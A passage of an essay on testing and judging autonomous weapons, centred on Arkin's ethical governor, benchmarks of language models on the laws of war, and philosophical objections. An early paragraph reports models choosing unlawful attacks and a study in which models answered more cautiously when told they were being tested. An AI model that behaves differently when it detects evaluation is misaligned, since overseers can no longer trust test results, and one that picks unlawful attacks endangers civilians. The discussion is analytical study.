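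Newer models did better on a test from March 2026, but they still chose unlawful attacks. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of cases and the small model Llama-3.2-3B in 31%. Compressing the small model to save memory reduced its compliance to 7.5%. Drones may have to run small, compressed models like this on board. Three of the nine models also judged the answers, which could have biased the results. They used checklists written by lawyers, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

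Models score higher on questions that test only knowledge of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents, and the best models answered about 95% correctly. One question concerns an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths are excessive. *ARMOR 2025* also counts every refusal to answer as a failure, which is reasonable for a legal adviser but the opposite of Arkin's rule that a robot may always hold fire.

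Test results may also change when a model is told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that this was a test of their alignment with human values lowered every model's score and cut the average from about 21 to 7. The experiment concerned starting wars, and the added sentence was unusually blunt, so it doesn't show that a targeting system would behave differently in battle. But if software can distinguish a test from real use, even 3,000 independent trials sample the wrong situations. A governor that evaluates fixed formulas doesn't have this weakness, which is a good reason to keep it separate from any language model that proposes targets.

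Language models could help testers draw up scenarios, but they tend to leave things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on analysing fictional military crises. The models made 58% of the required points that were stated in a single document, but only 33% of those they had to infer. An army that relied on such a model to list dangerous situations would probably miss many of the less obvious ones.

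### The legal review

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, has had its own policy of legal reviews since 1974. Only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews regularly, and the Protocol doesn't require them to publish the results.

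For a rifle, the reviewer mainly has to consider whether the bullets cause unnecessary suffering and whether the rifle can be aimed accurately, and can leave distinction and proportionality to the soldier who fires it. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of the soldier's decision, so the reviewer also has to know how often the weapon misidentifies civilians, in what surroundings it does so, and what assumptions any proofs depend on. Few lawyers can assess that without help from engineers.

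A review can't establish that every attack by the robot will satisfy the constraints, because it covers the weapon's expected use. The most useful result may be a conditional approval, such as one that allows attacks on tanks in open desert but no use in towns. The commander must receive the condition in words he can apply. A major update to the recognition software should lead to a new review. If the software learns during missions, the weapon in use may no longer be the one the reviewer approved.

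### No violations, or fewer than soldiers?

Someone also has to decide which test result is good enough. Arkin requires the design to block every unethical lethal response, so a single violation should count as a failure. That standard is fair when testing whether the software obeys its formulas, since a proof can cover every input, but it can't work for perception, because no number of error-free trials brings the upper bound on the error rate down to zero.

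Arkin's own standard for the battlefield is that robots should behave better than human soldiers, even if they aren't perfect. A robot can be sacrificed to avoid killing the wrong person. It won't shoot a prisoner out of anger over a comrade's death, and it could report violations that soldiers might keep quiet about. If he is right, banning robots that make a few mistakes could lead to more civilian deaths.

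Arkin supports his view of soldiers with a survey by a US Army mental health team, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Said torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
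| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant when it wasn't necessary | 4% | 7% |

These disturbing figures support Arkin's claim that soldiers under stress can't be relied on to follow the law, but the survey doesn't measure unlawful killing. Most of these questions are about attitudes, and the one about conduct covers hitting and kicking. Some respondents may have hidden what they had done or expressed views they never acted on. The survey also didn't record how many times the troops fired their weapons, so a tester can't use it to calculate unlawful killings per attack and compare that rate with the robot's.

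Human soldiers and the robot could face the same simulated scenes. If the soldiers made two unlawful attacks in every 1,000 decisions (an invented figure), the robot would need to make about 1,500 decisions in those scenes without an unlawful attack to support a claim that it does at least as well. But people in a simulator aren't afraid of dying and haven't just watched a friend die, so the comparison would leave out the conditions in which Arkin expects robots to do better.

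The result also depends on which humans the army compares the robot with. An infantryman in an ambush may shoot too early because he fears for his life, but the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is thousands of kilometres from the danger. Several of the robot's advantages come from having nobody on board, and an army can have those without letting the machine choose targets. It is often fairer to compare the robot with a remote pilot who has the same sensors and the same time to look.

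Robots with a lower error rate than soldiers could still kill more people unlawfully if they attack more often. If soldiers make 10,000 attacks and 0.2% are unlawful, that is 20. If robots halve that rate but make 30,000 attacks because they are cheap and safe to send, 30 are unlawful. Robots can also share a fault, so a bad update can affect every robot in an army at once, whereas one soldier's misunderstanding usually affects one patrol.

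Neither pass mark is enough alone. It seems better to require proof that the code satisfies its formulas and to reject any robot that, in a test, attacks an openly marked hospital or a soldier who is clearly surrendering. For doubtful cases, the army could require a lower error rate than the best available human alternative and set a separate limit on the total number of attacks.

An army could measure that rate under real conditions by running the robot's software, disconnected from the weapons, on aircraft that people control and recording what it would have attacked. The software and the crews would face the same situations, including ones no tester had thought of. Someone would still have to find out afterwards who the people on the ground had been. Even with reporters investigating, the Pentagon took 19 days to acknowledge that the 2021 drone strike on the aid worker in Kabul had killed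 only civilians.

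## Whether a response that satisfies the constraints is ethical

If a robot fires only when correctly written constraints allow it, each of its killings is ethical under Arkin's definition. But "ethical" here only means that the lethal response satisfies C, which doesn't show that the killing is right in the everyday sense. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) acknowledge this in a footnote in *The Future of War*. They use the word "in a pragmatic way" for a weapon that follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

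Arkin's own usage is less consistent. In 2008 he wrote that robots should not behave "illegally or unethically", which sounds like two requirements. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Weng asked him what an ethical robot is, and his answer included adhering to the same principles as an ethical person. Later in the interview he said that capturing all of human morality is currently impossible.

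He chose the law as the standard partly for practical reasons. In a paper published by UNODA (2017), he notes that philosophers disagree about the correct ethical framework, but says just war theory is the agreed basis for ethical behaviour in battle. That agreement is a good reason to build a robot to that standard, but a treaty contains what rival states were willing to sign, and a decent soldier may refuse to do some of what it allows.

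### A girl with a radio

Paul Scharre describes such a refusal in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was in a small team of American soldiers on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of about five or six walked slowly around their position with two goats. The soldiers heard chirping, which came from a radio she was using to report where they were. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. Scharre says nobody in the team had considered shooting her.

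He argues that the law would have allowed it. Someone who passes an enemy's position to fighters about to attack is taking a direct part in hostilities and so loses civilian protection under the law, whatever their age. A robot with orders to engage enemy lookouts and no constraint about children would have fired on the girl, and her death would have been "ethical" in Arkin's sense.

The law may protect her a little more than this. The Red Cross guidance on direct participation also says that an attacker should use no more force than is necessary in the circumstances. If the soldiers could have safely taken the radio from her, that guidance would count against shooting. Several military lawyers reject this part of the guidance, though, and it wouldn't protect her if the soldiers couldn't reach her.

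Arkin could fix this case with an order not to attack children, since orders may be stricter than the law. It would be a good order, although it would give the Taliban a reason to send more children and require the robot to estimate ages from a distance. But someone would have to think of the case before giving the order, whereas Scharre's team did not need one.

### A man in the bath

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer discusses soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot because he was off guard. One of them, the poet Robert Graves, saw a German bathing behind the lines about 700 yards away during the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man.

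Walzer accepts that the rules of war permit the shot. The German hasn't surrendered and isn't wounded, and after his bath he will pick up his rifle. But Walzer argues that a man in a bath looks like a fellow human being rather than an enemy, which makes the soldier reluctant to kill him.

Under Arkin's definition, both the shot and the decision to hold fire out of mercy are acceptable. But a robot with a standing order to attack enemy soldiers would have no reason to hold fire. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin discusses soldiers' unwillingness to shoot in a section on human failings. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of about 400 men had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned that study, but if even part of it is right, many soldiers survived because their enemies were reluctant to shoot, a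 reluctance that a robot would not have.

The German bather's case is a weaker objection to Arkin than the girl's. Most people who would be horrified by her death would probably regard his as sad but acceptable, especially if he might kill someone the next day. Graves's reluctance also didn't save him, because Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Mercy that varies from one soldier to another is poor protection. An order not to attack soldiers far from the fighting would protect many more people, though few commanders would issue one.

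### Lawful killing in an unjust war

Suppose now that the robot aircraft belongs to an invading army and the six men with rifles are defending their town. They leave the clinic and walk along an empty road, where the robot kills them. The attack breaks no rule on conduct in war.

In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that it is wrong to kill people defending a town against an unjust invasion. A person loses the right not to be attacked by doing certain things, such as wrongly threatening others. The defenders do nothing wrong by resisting, so they keep that right. McMahan compares the invader to a murderer who kills a police officer trying to stop him. The murderer can't claim self-defence just because the officer was about to shoot.

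Under proportionality, the military advantage is supposed to justify the civilian harm. But if McMahan is right, an advantage that helps an unjust invasion succeed has no moral value to weigh against a patient's death. An unjust invader's robot might correctly calculate that an attack is lawful even though nothing could justify the deaths.

Walzer argues that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other because each is a danger to the other. He holds the political leaders who started the war responsible for the aggression, rather than ordinary soldiers, who often have little choice about serving and little reliable information about whether their country is in the right. McMahan replies that pressure and ignorance may excuse a soldier but don't make the killing right. He still thinks the law should treat both sides alike for now, because nearly every army believes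 its cause is just and would claim any extra rights given to the just side.

Both philosophers can therefore support the law from which Arkin takes his constraints, but they disagree about whether obeying it makes a killing morally acceptable. Robots make Walzer's position harder to hold, because if an invader sends only machines, the defenders have no invading soldiers to endanger. The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a similar worry about riskless warfare in 2002. One can answer that the defenders may still threaten people elsewhere, but that depends on the case, and Walzer's account was meant to cover soldiers in general.

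The argument that armies ought to use robots to protect their own troops has a similar limit. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that Bradley Strawser's defence of remotely piloted drones applies only if the war is just. An army's duty not to expose its soldiers to unnecessary danger doesn't justify using robots to pursue an unjust aim.

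### Four considerations beyond the law

Arkin now separates legal compliance from some of these concerns. In their paper on reliably ethical weapons, Arkin and colleagues say the law doesn't address every ethical concern a soldier might have, and they name four things that go beyond it. Each could become a constraint to some extent. The constraints below are illustrations that don't come from the paper.

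| Consideration | What it asks | A possible constraint | What the constraint would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | Attack in a more honourable way, or abandon a lawful attack that would be unjust | Don't attack people who are bathing or burying their dead | Dishonourable acts nobody listed |
| Effects after the war | Avoid creating new enemies or destroying things civilians will need | Don't strike these waterworks and power stations | Resentment nobody predicted |
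| The soldier's dilemma | Look for an alternative when every choice is bad, as with a child soldier | Don't attack anyone who may be under 15 | Cases in which sparing the child costs other lives |
| Double intention | Try to reduce civilian harm and accept the cost of doing so | Choose the least harmful attack that achieves the aim | How much cost to accept |

Arkin and colleagues say that killing a child soldier who shows open hostility may be legal because a soldier has a right to defend himself. A robot has no life to defend, so that justification applies only if the child threatens someone else. In this case, a robot could be held to a stricter rule than a soldier without much harm to anyone.

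They also include fighting in a war one considers unjust among the soldier's dilemmas. A constraint handles this consideration worst. An engineer could write "do not fire if the war is unjust", but the government that started the war would decide whether that condition was true. Both sides would enter "false", so both armies' robots would keep firing.

Every added prohibition reduces the set of launches the constraints allow, so with enough work that set might contain only launches that are ethical in the everyday sense. But if McMahan is right, almost no launch by an unjust invader is ethical. There may be exceptions, such as launches that stop a defender from massacring civilians. In all other cases, an adequate constraint would have to keep the invader's weapons switched off.

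Arkin and colleagues record the four considerations as optional letters in a weapon's readiness level, rather than as constraints: A for double intention, B for honour, C for assurance about the decision to go to war, and D for reasoning that helps a soldier with difficult choices. Effects after the war have no letter of their own. Scoring these things separately is more candid than calling every lawful attack ethical, but a commander could give the letters no weight.

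### Acting for the right reasons

More constraints might protect the girl with the radio, but they would not answer an objection to every killing by a machine, however well chosen the target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted such an objection. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) explains that they thought many earlier objections were contingent, because they relied on shortcomings that better technology might remove.

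They argue that whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war should make them for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for reasons at all. They conclude that something is morally wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, even when it chooses the same targets as a good soldier would.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is fighting a just war against them, and he kills only lawful targets. His actions would still disturb most people, who wouldn't want the army to send him. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by moral reasons. A robot is more like the sociopath, since it doesn't hate anyone. Armies can't always screen out sociopaths, but Purves and his co-authors distinguish accepting that a few will get in from deliberately deploying large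 numbers of them.

The second premise depends on what acting for a reason requires. The accounts they discuss require a person to have something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of an action, or to find that consideration salient. They think software can do neither. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that this relies on an outdated picture of AI, and that a useful military robot would have to respond appropriately to human blame. This objection may become a serious one for sophisticated AI systems, but it doesn't apply to Arkin's governor, which evaluates formulas and doesn't understand why shooting a patient is wrong.

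A better defence of Arkin is that the reasons belong to people. Blog of the APA argues that robots inherit their goals from humans, and that they can malfunction but can't commit war crimes. It quotes the philosopher George Lucas, who treats morality and legality as properties of the whole system of people and machines. On this view, the officer who sent the robot must have had good reasons for killing the six men, and nobody needs to ask whether the robot had them, just as nobody asks this about a bullet.

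This reply is more convincing when the mission is narrower. It works well if the officer launched the robot at those six men ten minutes earlier, but less well if he wrote a standing order last week and has never heard of them. In the second case, he had a reason to attack enemy fighters in general, but a classifier chose these people.

A second reply is that outcomes for civilians matter more than motives. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 20 civilians in every 10,000 attacks and robots in the same situations would kill 10 (both figures are invented). Choosing the soldiers for their better reasons would mean ten more civilian deaths, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that to the victims' families. Purves and his co-authors largely concede this. They say their objection always counts against the robot, but that a big enough moral improvement over soldiers can outweigh it.

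Their discussion of landmines shows why they need this concession. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, whereas a smart mine that could spare civilians would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. Their argument therefore counts against the smart mine but not the ordinary one. They accept this and say that the smart mine would still be morally better in one respect, because it could spare civilians. If so, the objection is real but rather weak compared with the importance of saving a child's life.

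Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that most defenders of robotic weapons have appealed to consequences, and base their own defence on just war theory instead. They ask whether the technology redistributes risk fairly. If a robot makes everyone in a district safer, each person there has a reason to prefer it. If it halves total deaths but puts farmers who carry rifles at greater risk than soldiers would, those farmers can still complain. A test that measures only the overall error rate would not detect the greater risk to the farmers.

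### Dignity

In the early 2010s, Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a machine should not decide whether a person dies. They argued that a machine can't understand what a human life is worth, so letting it decide treats the person as an object to be processed. No human considers whether to spare the person, and the person has nobody to appeal to. Heyns and Asaro considered this an insult to the person's dignity, even if the person is a lawful target.

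Sparrow makes a related argument in *Robots and respect*. He thinks the duty to attack only certain people rests on something other than good consequences. He also thinks that even enemies are owed respect for their humanity, and that killing them with autonomous weapons fails to show it. But he admits that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a commander's means of killing, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

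Arkin denies that his robots are moral agents, so he would accept only the weaker version. Convention can still matter a great deal. Mutilating a dead soldier doesn't hurt him, yet most people regard it as an outrage because of what it expresses. If people everywhere came to see death by robot as degrading, an army that used robots would knowingly express contempt. But conventions change, and people might get used to robots as they have to bombers.

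Jenkins and Purves reply, in a paper also titled *Robots and respect*, that autonomous weapons don't really differ in this respect from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference and never learn who was there. If dignity requires a human to consider each victim, most modern bombardment violates it too. A critic who objects only to robots therefore has to explain why, although the comparison doesn't show that killing by robot is respectful, since bombardment may be disrespectful too.

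Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to find a moral difference between the artillery crew's shell and the robot's missile. They suggest that soldiers have a sort of contract with one another. Each gives up his right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of that right. A commander therefore can't pass the permission to attack on to a robot. On this view, the shell is acceptable in a way that the missile is not, because people chose the shell's target.

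Real wars offer little evidence of the contract. Conscripts agree to very little, and mines have killed soldiers for well over a century. Even a willing soldier might prefer facing an enemy weapon that recognised his surrender to facing a human gunner who couldn't see him. The dignity argument also fits civilian deaths poorly, because being shot by an enraged soldier who fully understands what a human life is worth is no more dignified than being killed by a malfunctioning machine.

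### A governor without a conscience

Andreas Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects to the whole idea of an ethical governor. He says Arkin confuses laws, just war rules, rules of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties. He also thinks the comparison with Watt's governor is misleading.

The first concerns interests. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army wants to win, but a working governor may stop an attack it wants to make. The same organisation writes the rules, operates the robot and benefits when the rules are loose. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias adds that enemies have an interest in being treated morally but can't inspect the code. He would want independent outsiders to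 design the moral software and the public to be able to read it.

The second concerns correction. A steam governor measures how far an engine's speed is from a set value and corrects it. Matthias argues that morality has no such value for every situation, and that it depends on conscience and dissent and sometimes requires rejecting the standard one has been given.

In the interview, Matthias also attacks the rules of engagement that Arkin cites from the Kosovo conflict. One rule protects civilian objects, while another makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets if they fly over enemy territory. Matthias reads the second as covering airliners and concludes that the rules contradict each other. This is his weakest point, because in Arkin's prototype a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so a robot that recognised the airliner would hold fire. The contradiction would show that the rules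 are badly drafted, but this matters less for a machine that is always allowed to do nothing than for a moral theory.

The problem of interests is serious, but institutions can reduce it. An army could let outside lawyers examine the constraints, keep records that a court can obtain, and require two people with separate keys to authorize any change. States already accept limits that rule out some attacks, partly because they want the same limits to protect their own people. These measures don't require the governor to be an ethical agent, and Arkin never claimed that it was one.

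Soldiers' dissent is harder to replace. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between villagers and the soldiers who were killing them, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. A robot with a working governor would have done better than most of the soldiers there, because it would not have shot the villagers, but it would not have intervened as Thompson did. My Lai was also plainly illegal. The governor would not block an attack that was lawful but wrong, whereas a soldier might still refuse to take part. An army of robots would also remove a check on unjust wars, since leaders would no longer need thousands of people willing to fight.

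### Arkin's own standard

Ryan Tonkens (2012) sympathises with Arkin's motive and agrees that if armies use these machines, they ought to program them to behave ethically. He doesn't demand that robots have a conscience, but he objects that Arkin wants more ethical conduct in war and hasn't shown that the robots would achieve it.

Tonkens says it isn't clear whether robots could behave better than humans. Even if they could, humans would still be fighting and committing crimes. Better behaviour by one part of an army doesn't make the war as a whole more ethical, or show that lethal robots are the best way to prevent human crimes.

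Invented numbers illustrate the middle steps. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks and its soldiers break the law in 0.2% of them, or 20. Robots take over 3,000 attacks and never break the law. If the soldiers' rate stays the same in the remaining 7,000, violations fall to 14. But if those attacks are the most difficult and frightening ones and the soldiers' rate rises to 0.3%, violations increase to 21.

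That division of labour is quite likely under Arkin's plan. He would keep robots out of counterinsurgencies, but his main evidence of soldiers' misconduct is a survey from Iraq in 2006, where the war was largely a counterinsurgency. The robots would therefore be absent from the kind of war in which the survey found misconduct.

Arkin also reports problems that armies can work on without robots. Despite their training, 28% of the soldiers and 31% of the marines had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond. A third of the marines didn't agree that their superiors had made it clear not to mistreat civilians. Arkin lists weak leadership, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count among the possible causes of war crimes. Some of these problems would affect robots too, because the same commanders would write the robots' orders.

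Arkin can answer that armies have long tried training and civilians are still being murdered. He compares robots with soldiers "under comparable circumstances", so he isn't refuted if other crimes continue. If a robot would kill fewer people than a soldier on a particular mission, that is a fair reason to use it there, but it isn't yet evidence that wars with robots would be better.

Umbrello and colleagues offer a more radical solution. If humans would keep committing crimes as long as they remained in war, armies should fight only with robots that obey the law. They acknowledge the objection that cheap, expendable weapons could make leaders more willing to start wars. They reply in part that the robots could also deter attacks, and they imagine a state threatening to "poison your streams, set fire to your farms". The law of war bans poison and protects the food and water that civilians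 depend on, so a robot that is ethical in their sense would have to refuse, and the threat is a bluff unless the state can switch the constraints off.
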